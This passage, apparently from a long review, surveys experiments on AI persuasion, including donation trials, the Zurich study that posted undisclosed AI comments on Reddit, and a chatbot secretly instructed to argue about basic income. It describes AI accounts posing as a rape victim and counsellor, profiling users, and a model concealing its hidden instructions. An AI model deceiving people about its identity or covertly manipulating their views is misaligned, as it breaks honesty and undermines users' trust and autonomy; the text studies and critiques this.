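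Participants were much more willing to do things that cost them nothing. At the end of the first study, they could switch the money they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The share who kept it with the petition's organisation was 11.3 percentage points higher after a persuasive conversation. DeepMind found a similar pattern with Gemini.

### Attitudes and actions

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions and assumes that whatever changes them will also change behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by checking whether the experimental conditions that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. If they did, the correlation between the two effects would be close to 1. The first study had 15 conditions, combining five models with three kinds of persuasive instructions, and the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on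 signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second study, the correlation was 0.18.

These correlations are weak evidence that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated. The 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 with 15 points and from about −0.60 to 0.79 with eight, so even a fairly strong relationship is possible. The points are also uncertain. Each condition in the first study had only about 430 people, and the resulting random error pulls a correlation towards zero.

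The correlations are also across conditions, not individuals, so within every condition, the people whose support rose the most may still have been the most likely to sign.

Comparing the instructions directly gives better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random and each comparison involved thousands of people. In the first study, telling models to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mixture of other instructions. But the two raised signing rates by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second study, providing facts was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes but was the worst for getting signatures.

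In conditions where participants said they had learned more, their attitudes changed more (r = 0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second), but they were no more likely to sign the petition (r = −0.15 and −0.16). Fifteen data points are enough to establish a correlation as strong as 0.87, which has a confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.96.

One explanation is that the conversations affected people differently. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from those who did. Someone who already rates her support for the petition on pigs 7 out of 7 can't rate it any higher, but she may never have signed anything. The researchers checked whether the scale's upper limit could explain the whole pattern and concluded that it could not.

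Most people who read a flood appeal presumably already agree that flood victims deserve help, so an opinion survey could easily miss the effect of a picture that got them to donate.

### Why facts change minds

The evidence that facts change attitudes is much stronger than the evidence on what changes behaviour. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 people talked to models given one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models given only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as they could. Facts also did better than storytelling. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which rely on people's values and experiences, did worse than the basic instruction.

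Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of attitude change. In the later contest between AI and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from unrestricted models and about 12 from models limited to human length and speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

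After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 extra, and their effect on attitudes rose by one point, which could have been chance. This doesn't show that the theory is wrong, because at 0.30 points per claim we would expect an increase of only about half a point, too small for the experiment to detect.

Nobody has varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Limiting the length and speed of a model's replies also made people enjoy the conversations less and feel less understood, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by more. The researchers also don't know why more claims should help. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a mental shortcut. Exploiting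 that shortcut would come close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones. In the contest with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

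Whether an appeal is factual or emotional therefore doesn't determine whether it is honest or manipulative. A model that delivers 37 claims in 14 minutes, some of them false, misrepresents the facts to someone who has no time to check them. A truthful description of a frightened child appeals to emotion, but it may neither misrepresent the facts nor leave the person without time to check them.

### Emotional activation and its rivals

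If facts don't drive behaviour, emotion might do so. The second petition study compared an emotional strategy with seven others, with about 1,000 people for each strategy and 2,000 in the control group.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Increase in signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Settle when, where and how the person would sign | 21.2 |
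| Commitment escalation | Lead the person in small steps from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Rouse empathy and outrage through vivid imagery, perspective-taking and injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how doing nothing would feel | 16.2 to 20.6 |
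| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

Emotional activation was one of four strategies that scored between commitment escalation and issue information. Those four averaged about 19 points. Emotional activation therefore scored at most 4.4 points higher than plain facts about the issue, and comparisons between two groups of this size are uncertain by roughly 3.5 to 4 points either way. It also scored at least three points lower than the combined strategy, in which the model could use emotion whenever it seemed likely to help.

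Signing rates differed among the eight strategies by more than chance would readily explain (χ²(7) = 22.42, p = .002), but the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 percentage points apart. The strategies' effects on support for the petition varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that emotion has a special power to make people act. If it did, vivid descriptions of injustice should have clearly outperformed a discussion of when and where to sign. Even the least effective strategy had more than three-quarters of the effect of emotional activation, so most of the effect probably came from what all the conversations had in common. In each one, a model talked with the participant one-on-one, argued for the same petition and led up to the same request.

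The study can't show how much any strategy added to these basics because it had no group in which the model explained the petition neutrally and asked people to sign. If such a conversation raised signing by 15 points, emotional activation would have added about one to six points. If it raised signing by only two points, emotion and facts would both have large effects that happened to be about equal.

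People who talked to the emotional model do seem to have felt something, so tameness probably doesn't explain why those conversations failed. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced the process each strategy was meant to produce, and the strategies generally scored highest on their own process. As with the imagined child on Christmas Day, stronger feelings did not bring a correspondingly large change in behaviour.

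A better objection is that the factual conversations were emotional too. As Hobbs argues, bare facts about suffering can upset people, and several of the petitions were about suffering. If people in both groups felt sad or angry, similar results would not show that these feelings were unimportant. An experimenter could better separate the effects of facts and emotion by using petitions on dry subjects, such as the voting system, though it might be hard to make emotional appeals about them.

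The emotional model also had to describe scenes in words. A photograph might work better, but the distressing picture in Genç and colleagues' chatbot experiment probably reduced donations.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage at all. If so, a picture might help a charity most by getting people to open its letters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubts that AI that persuades people in tests will easily influence them in the real world.

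### Save the Children and the professional canvassers

The last experiment comparing AI with human experts tested whether a model could raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,888 people chat by text with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or an AI that discussed a neutral subject. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. After the chat, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

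The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the most successful. The researchers told Claude to use concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average gift from the £1 bonus by 21.3p (95% interval 16.6p to 26.0p), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p). Most of Claude's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, but those who did gave 12.9p more on average.

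Claude was about three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is much less certain than the 14.7p gap between them (11.3p to 18.1p). Only 341 people had the neutral conversation, so each comparison with the control group is fairly imprecise. Claude may have been ten times as effective if the canvassers' true effect was near the bottom of its range, or only twice as effective if it was near the top.

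The canvassers also normally talk to people, but here they had to type every word live, without pasting in prepared text. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each, a much bigger decision than how to divide a pound that a researcher has just provided.

Even so, the effect is large compared with those in the research on identified victims. Lee and Feeley's average effect was about 20 cents out of $5, or 4% of the money available, while Claude's was 21%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Claude's appeal was compared with no appeal, while theirs is the difference between one appeal and another. But a charity doesn't seem to need a picture of a child, or even a story about one, to get people to give real money.

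The results don't show that facts raise more money than emotional appeals. Claude used only one strategy, so we don't know whether a story about a hungry girl would have worked better. In the petition study, impact information and emotional activation both ranked in the middle of the strategies tested.

Participants' ratings of the conversations don't establish how Claude persuaded them. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven processes from the petition study, including emotional activation, even though the researchers had told it to pursue only one. The largest gaps were for making a concrete plan and building up commitment, followed by impact information. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated Claude highly on everything. Asking donors how much a sad picture moved them would have the same problem.

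### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back. People from the Save the Children experiment received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to donate. About four and a half months after their conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. People who had talked to Claude gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more, so at most about a third of Claude's original advantage remained.

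Changes in attitudes on political issues lasted slightly better. About 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the earlier study, GPT-4o's effect fell by more than half within a month, so much of the fading probably happens early, though the two studies used different models and issues.

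Whether an effect lasts matters less for donations than for beliefs. Save the Children keeps the 21p even if the donor's feelings fade, whereas a persuader gains nothing if someone changes their mind about immigration but changes it back before the election. A brief effect can also have lasting consequences if people commit to something while it is strong. For example, some Swedes signed up for monthly donations after seeing the photograph of Alan Kurdi. The people who signed petitions had agreed to receive emails, so the organisations running the petitions can ask them for support again.

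The follow-up can't show whether anyone regretted their gift. A donor who felt tricked and one who had forgotten the conversation might both give the usual amount the second time. To look for the sense of betrayal that Sunstein describes, researchers would have to ask donors directly. Four months later would be a good time, because the warmth of the conversation would have worn off.

### Two other donation trials in text

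A model's writing can persuade people to give more to a charity even without a conversation. In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,952 people to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. A persuasive conversation with a model increased the foundation's share by 46.6% compared with a control conversation, while a fixed, model-written message increased it by 28.7%.

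These are relative increases. If the control group had given the foundation 30 cents, for example, the fixed message would have raised that to about 39 cents and the conversation to about 44. The message therefore achieved around three-fifths of the conversation's gain without any interaction, which is encouraging for researchers who want to study letters and adverts instead of chatbots.

White and colleagues personalised the conversations but not the message, so the remaining difference could come from the tailoring or from the exchange itself. Tailoring may have contributed little, since in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, giving models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point to their effect on attitudes. The malaria experiment also measured only how people divided money between charities, so an appeal could do well by taking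 money from another charity without increasing the total given.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared AI with human writers. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans saw six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and divided 10 cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. Students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote the other half in the first experiment, and members of the public competing for $10 prizes did so in the second.

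AI posts raised more than human posts in both experiments, but the amounts were tiny. In the first, an AI post received an average of 14.2% of the 10 cents and a human post 12.7%, a difference of 0.15 cents. In the second, the averages were 13.3% and 10.5%. Everyone saw both kinds of post side by side, and money given to one charity could not go to another. The experiments therefore show which posts people preferred, but not whether total giving would increase if a charity switched to AI writing.

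The researchers also had some posts tailored to readers' age, sex, politics and religion. In both experiments, posts that matched the reader's traits raised more than posts tailored to a different kind of reader, but they outperformed untailored posts only in the second. A charity with unreliable data about its donors might do better to send everyone the same appeal.

GPT-4.5's posts contained more emotional and moral language than the human ones. The additional emotion was positive, and the posts did not differ reliably in negative tone, so if emotional wording gave the AI its small advantage, it was hopeful wording rather than sad. But the AI posts also used longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and Caffier and colleagues did not vary any of these features separately. To test whether the emotion mattered, they would have to show readers warm and neutral versions of the same post, with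 the same facts in each.

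## Covert persuasion experiments and the ethics of testing

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, who talked to AI models, debaters and canvassers, had all agreed to take part in research, but they weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. Readers of a real charity appeal haven't agreed to anything, so researchers who want realistic results may be tempted to test pictures on them without asking. Two teams have run text experiments without fully informed consent. One didn't ask for consent, and the other obtained it but hid most of what it was testing.

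### AI comments on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, without telling its users or moderators. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, an AI judge compared them, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner after a random delay. The researchers tailored some replies by having a model read the user's earlier posts and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the prompt for this step falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

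The accounts also made false claims about who was writing. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one posed as a victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The accounts posted 1,783 comments in total, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The moderators later released 1,532 of them, and Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of these claimed an identity in the first person, counting any claimed job or background. An AI model labelled the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed checked its identity labels in only 100 cases.

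The researchers measured success in "deltas", the marks that users give to replies that change or seriously challenge their view. A delta doesn't show whether the change lasted. Some users pointed out that the researchers couldn't be sure they were debating people rather than other bots.

### Advice, complaints and a defence

According to Swissinfo, the university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 as one of four tests, the only one with bots. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead without following it. To comply with the platform's rules, they would have had to get the moderators' permission or drop the experiment.

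The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the moderators also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, arguing that publishing the study would encourage more intrusions of this kind. The university formally warned the study's leader but replied that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal.

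Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish their results, and the university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They argued that people come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, and said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. They also said their work could help communities protect users from more malicious AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

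The strongest part of this defence is that the question is important, since companies and governments could run the same operation without telling anyone. But users had asked for arguments from other people and instead received invented life stories from accounts that had profiled them. Checking each comment for harmful content doesn't solve this, because a false claim to have survived rape is harmful even in a polite argument, and might lead a real survivor to share her own story in reply.

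The researchers also had less deceptive options. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without showing AI comments to forum users. That method wouldn't have captured a live debate, but the researchers could have approximated one with volunteers on a private copy of the forum.

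The university described the risks as minimal, but in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that participants have to know about potential risks even when those risks are low. The forum may also have suffered. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether its members would still trust that they were talking to people. Any loss of trust would also affect people who never met one of the bots, so apologising to individual users couldn't fully repair it.

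### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked participants for consent. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform similar to ChatGPT. Before joining, people learned how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers do not say they told participants the subject of the persuasion or the chatbot's hidden instructions. The ethics boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review.

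After 3,160 people had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks under a confidential instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same period. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

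A suspicious participant probably couldn't have learned the truth by asking. In simulated exchanges, the platform's default model kept its instructions confidential when questioned.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. A single open conversation moved them 0.36 standard deviations. If answers to a question about a $1,500 monthly payment had been votes, the hidden arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

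One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely found an opening. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw a mention, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Assignment to the hidden persuasion raised the chance of having at least one conversation that argued the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing by this figure estimates the effect on the people whom the arguments reached:

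0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity can't fully explain the difference. The hidden arguments were also much shorter (a median of 54 words, compared with 212). Many of them came days or weeks before the final survey, whereas people gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation.

Everyone in a paid survey receives the message, but that isn't guaranteed in ordinary life. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, it has no pretext for bringing up basic income or showing a picture of a flooded village. The result is less relevant to a charity that can print the picture on an envelope or buy an advert. Participants also earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations and knew they might encounter persuasion, so the setting was closer to ordinary life than a paid survey but did not quite match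 it.

Some participants seem to have noticed the persuasion. Compared with people who had the unmodified chatbot throughout, the hidden group agreed slightly more (by 0.13 standard deviations) that the platform was trying to persuade them and was slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that slipped emotional pictures into its chatbot's answers might similarly lose customers, perhaps faster, since a picture is harder to overlook than a sentence.

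### A belief left uncorrected

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails, so the small effect doesn't settle whether the concealment was acceptable. Participants also have an interest in learning afterwards what happened to them. Velez and colleagues describe no debriefing, though they may have held one.

A correction seems more important for their pilot experiment, which had a larger effect. For nine days in July 2026, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. One group's chatbot argued that social media benefits mental health and did not volunteer the risks, while the other group's gave a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations on an index of five questions. Eight weeks later, people who had used it were still about 0.1 standard deviations less inclined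 to agree that scientists consider social media harmful for mental health. This effect had mostly disappeared by the ninth week.

The paper doesn't describe a correction for the pilot either. An immediate debriefing would have revealed that the platform used hidden instructions, about a week before the main experiment began. Long experiments can therefore give researchers a reason not to correct a one-sided impression.

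### Whether disclosure spoils the result

Full disclosure can remove the effect that a researcher wants to measure. To measure how much more people give because they wrongly believe that an AI-generated child is real, an experimenter can't tell them beforehand that the child doesn't exist. But if manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues hold, then an experimenter who hides the truth is also manipulating the participants.

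A general warning may be a reasonable middle course, because people can still be persuaded after receiving one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Participants knew they were talking to AI, and the consent form said that information in the study might not be accurate. In the first experiment, a model that argued for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100. The open conversation about basic income also worked well, although participants could easily tell that it was meant to persuade them.

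Neither experiment had an unwarned group, so it is unclear how much the warnings reduced the effects, if at all. The results still weaken the Zurich researchers' claim that they had to conceal the AI, since people can change their minds while knowing they are arguing with an AI. Disclosure would have changed their experiment without making it worthless. It might change experiments with charity pictures more, because the labelling experiments suggest people give less when they know a picture is AI-generated.

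### Research standards and pictures of suffering

The Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics from 1979, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make an informed choice. Beneficence means limiting harm and weighing it against the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

A warning about distress doesn't have to reveal a study's purpose, so respect for persons is easier to satisfy than the dilemma over disclosure suggests. People can agree to see "upsetting pictures of children in a flood" without learning that the researchers are comparing a weeping face with a calm one. Justice is harder to satisfy, because low-paid online workers may see hundreds of harrowing pictures, and families like those shown have no say in how the study portrays them.

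US regulations treat a study as minimal risk if the likely harm and discomfort are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. Most adults see sad charity adverts, so a picture of a hungry child would probably qualify, but not if a model chose it because it inferred that the viewer had lost a child. An ethics committee therefore has to consider who will see a picture and why it was chosen for them, as well as what it shows.

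The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if a study has significant value and no effective honest method is feasible. It also forbids deceiving people about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. A study comparing a distressed child's face with a calm one easily meets these rules, because the researcher can label both pictures as AI-generated. Deception is necessary only to test how much falsely believing the child is real adds to the picture's effect.

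The same code tells researchers to explain any deception as early as they can and to let people withdraw their data. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, did this by asking participants for consent again after telling them which news stories were false.

Withdrawal can distort the result, though. Suppose 1,000 people see a picture and give an average of 50p from a £1 bonus. After the debriefing, 100 people who gave the full £1 feel tricked and withdraw their data. The average for the other 900 is 44p, so the picture looks less effective than it was. To account for this, researchers can report how many people withdrew from each group and calculate the range of possible averages. In this example, each missing gift could be anything from nothing to £1, so the true average must lie between 40p and 50p.

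### What a debriefing removes

Debriefing is supposed to leave participants no worse off, but standard debriefing often fails to do this. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed people false information about Covid-19 vaccines. It raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with unrelated content. Among people who also received a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher.

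Clayton and colleagues, including Velez of the basic income experiment, then tested a more demanding debriefing. Right after answering the main questions, participants read a detailed correction and had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information. In two experiments, this made their beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. However, some participants may just have given the answer they had been told to affirm, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvement lasted.

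Costello and colleagues went further and had a second AI model rebut each false claim in conversation. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, though they measured it only straight after the correction. This was a good outcome because nearly all the theories were false. In a charity experiment, an equally strong correction might leave people too suspicious of honest appeals, so researchers should check trust in real charities as well as belief in the fake one.

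Some evidence covers longer periods. Greene and Murphy contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them invented Covid-19 news stories, each with a photograph, and then debriefing them that the stories were false. The average rating of how true the stories seemed had fallen from 29 to 21 out of 100. But after a second debriefing, 11.5% still said they remembered and believed the most persistent story, about a contact-tracing app. Every participant had received the first debriefing, so some of the decline may have happened without it.

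In *Unringing the bell*, very few people still had a false memory or belief three days after a debriefing. But only 101 of the 123 participants answered the follow-up survey, and the researchers acknowledge that people who felt aggrieved may have been less likely to reply. Follow-ups of deceptive studies may often miss aggrieved participants, whose responses are the most important to collect.

Pictures create a further problem because people can still remember an event after they stop believing it happened. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) filmed 20 people copying simple actions, such as saluting. Two days later, the participants watched a doctored video that falsely suggested they had performed two more. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake. The table shows average ratings from 1 to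 8.

| | Fake actions, before debriefing | Fake actions, after debriefing | Actions never shown, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that it happened | 5.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Memory of doing it | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The debriefing removed the false belief but only part of the false memory. Similarly, a donor might accept that an image of a drowned child was artificial but still picture the child's face. The experiment had only 20 participants and involved harmless actions, so it can't show how often this would happen or how distressing it would be.

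Debriefing can also correct a belief without relieving distress. These debriefing experiments dealt with news, conspiracies and false memories, so they give little evidence about whether a picture of suffering keeps upsetting people. In laboratory research on trauma, volunteers who watch films of serious injury or death often have unwanted memories of the scenes over the following days, though these usually fade. A still picture in an appeal is probably milder, but measuring distress only at the end of a session could miss a lasting reaction.

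### Vulnerable viewers and the people shown

Participants with a history of trauma need protection before they see any pictures. Asking everyone about past abuse or bereavement would be intrusive and could itself be upsetting. If researchers describe the pictures plainly beforehand, people can leave without explaining why, as long as they can also stop at any point without losing their pay. The drawback is that the results won't cover the people who may be most affected by such pictures in real life.

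Conversations need extra care because a participant may reveal something painful partway through. In the social media pilot, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to stop persuading and offer support if someone expressed distress. Their platform also alerted them to sensitive exchanges so they could respond. A model that sends pictures should be given the same instruction, which a static advert couldn't follow.

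The people in the photographs don't take part in the experiment, so participants' consent doesn't cover them. A flood survivor who let a charity use her photograph may not have agreed to let researchers make her look thinner or invent a story about her. Distorting a photograph so that nobody can recognise the person, as Majumder and colleagues did, gives some protection but may weaken the photograph's emotional effect. Researchers can use synthetic faces instead of a particular victim's photograph, though they should still check that a generated face doesn't closely resemble a real person.

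Synthetic faces also don't solve the problem of stereotypes. People can learn in a debriefing that a starving girl isn't real and still think everyone in her country lives like that. Researchers could add accurate information about the place and ask people from the community to review the pictures beforehand. They should also expect objections to the use of synthetic images itself, since most people in YouGov's survey opposed charities using them.

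Participants who donate to an invented charity, as in Google DeepMind's experiments, may have decided to help someone who doesn't exist. Returning the money restores their bonus, but it doesn't do the good they thought they had done. Sending it to a similar real charity would do some good, but only the donor can say whether they wanted that. The fairest solution is probably to explain the deception and let each donor choose between the two.

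### Safer tests and what they cost

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving up some realism.

| Safeguard | How it could work | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to possible deception | Tell everyone that some pictures or facts may be false and that they will learn which ones afterwards | Participants may be more suspicious than ordinary readers |
| Real charities | Use an existing charity, with its approval, and pass on every gift | People's opinions of the charity affect what they give |
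| Capped stakes | Let people donate only from a small bonus | The result may not apply to large or monthly gifts |
| Pre-screened pictures | Have clinicians and people from the communities shown reject the worst pictures | The test leaves out the most harrowing pictures a model can make |
| Staged exposure | Start with mild pictures and a few people, and continue only if distress stays below a set limit | The study takes longer, and events between stages may affect giving |

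US rules let researchers mislead participants in certain brief, harmless experiments without full ethics review, but only if the participants were told beforehand that they might be misled and agreed to it. Such a warning seems to interfere little with persuasion research, given how much Costello and colleagues' participants changed their minds after a similar one.

Pre-screening has a larger drawback because it may remove the most important pictures. If a model can produce images too distressing for any committee to approve, an experiment with milder pictures can't rule out that the distressing ones would manipulate people. Researchers can still measure how often the model makes such images, since that requires a few trained reviewers and no donors.

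A charity can keep much of the realism of a covert experiment without deceiving anyone if it varies only what it would be willing to defend to its donors. For example, it could send some supporters a truthful letter with a real, representative photograph and others the same letter without the photograph. Every gift would still go where the donor intended, though ethics committees may disagree about whether the test needs individual consent.

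## Designing a test of emotional images, with sample sizes

A charity can test whether a photograph increases donations by sending some supporters a letter with the photograph and others the same letter without it. Testing whether an AI-generated picture would raise as much, or whether the suffering in the picture made the difference, requires more versions of the appeal, more pictures, and far more people than most experiments on pictures have had.

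### Eight versions of one appeal

Suppose researchers want to test pictures for a flood appeal. They pay each participant a $5 bonus and let them give any share of it to a real flood charity. Chance decides which illustration each person sees:

- no picture
- a neutral picture, in which an AI-generated child stands calmly beside the floodwater
- an AI victim, in which the same AI-generated child stands in the same place, crying
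- a photograph of a real child crying beside the floodwater

Participants also read one of two randomly assigned texts, which either tells the story of one named child or gives statistics about thousands of families. Pairing each of the four illustrations with each of the two texts makes eight versions, an arrangement called a factorial design. Both texts should describe the depth of the water and how the charity will spend the money, so that every group learns the same important facts.

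| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral picture against no picture | Does a picture of a child help, even a calm one? |
| AI victim against neutral picture | Does visible distress help? |
| AI victim against no picture | What does the model's picture add to the words? |
| AI victim against photograph | Does the model's picture do better than a photographer's? |
| One child's story against statistics, both without pictures | Does identifying a victim in words help? |
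| The AI victim's gain with the story against its gain with statistics | Does the picture work better when the words identify the child? |

These comparisons measure persuasion. To test for manipulation as well, the researchers could add a picture that exaggerates the flood and see whether it raises more than an accurate one.

Researchers need the photograph to tell what AI adds. Suppose people give 30% of the bonus after reading the words alone, 35% when they also see the AI victim and 36% when they see the photograph instead. Without the photograph, the researchers might credit AI with an increase that any good picture would have produced. AI could still matter because it makes pictures cheaply and in large numbers, even if those pictures are no more persuasive than photographs.

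For a fair comparison, the photographer and the model should get the same brief, and the same person should choose from equal numbers of candidates. If the researchers choose the best of 50 AI pictures but have only one photograph, the AI picture may do better because they had more to choose from. A weak human-made picture would also make the model look better than it is. In *Can AI Models Be Used to Generate High-Quality Pictorial Stimuli* (Chen, Greene and colleagues, 2026), 995 people judged pictures meant to change consumers' behaviour and rated the AI-generated ones as more visually appealing and better at conveying the intended emotion. A difference in donations could therefore come from ordinary differences in quality.

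### How many people the test needs

For a comparison of two averages, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual gifts, and δ is the smallest true difference the researchers want to detect. The formula gives 80% power at the 5% level, so a true difference of δ will produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time. If there is no true difference, chance will produce one 5% of the time.

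The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², as *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains. An observed difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for a study to get a significant result 80% of the time. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounds 15.7 to 16 to make it easy to remember, and gives 21 for 90% power.

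Gifts in the Rokia experiments had a standard deviation of about $2 out of $5, or 40 percentage points (pp) of the money available. With the same spread, detecting a difference of 5 pp takes:

n = 15.7 × (40/5)² = 15.7 × 64 ≈ 1,005 people per group

| Difference to detect | In pp of the bonus | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents out of $5 | 5 | 1,005 |
| Lee and Feeley's average effect of identifying a victim, r = .05 | 4 | 1,570 |
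| 10 cents out of $5 | 2 | 6,280 |
| The same average corrected for publication bias, r = .002 | 0.16 | About 981,000 |

Halving the difference to detect quadruples the number of people the experiment needs. An experiment could realistically detect the 4-point effect, but not the corrected one, which is too small to matter in practice.

By this formula, Genç and colleagues' first chatbot experiment, with about 115 people for each kind of picture, had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about €1.40 or more out of €10. It could easily have missed any effect of a plausible size.

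The flood test uses participants efficiently because each comparison of illustrations can average over the two texts. Each of the four illustrations needs 1,005 people, half reading each text, for a total of 4,020.

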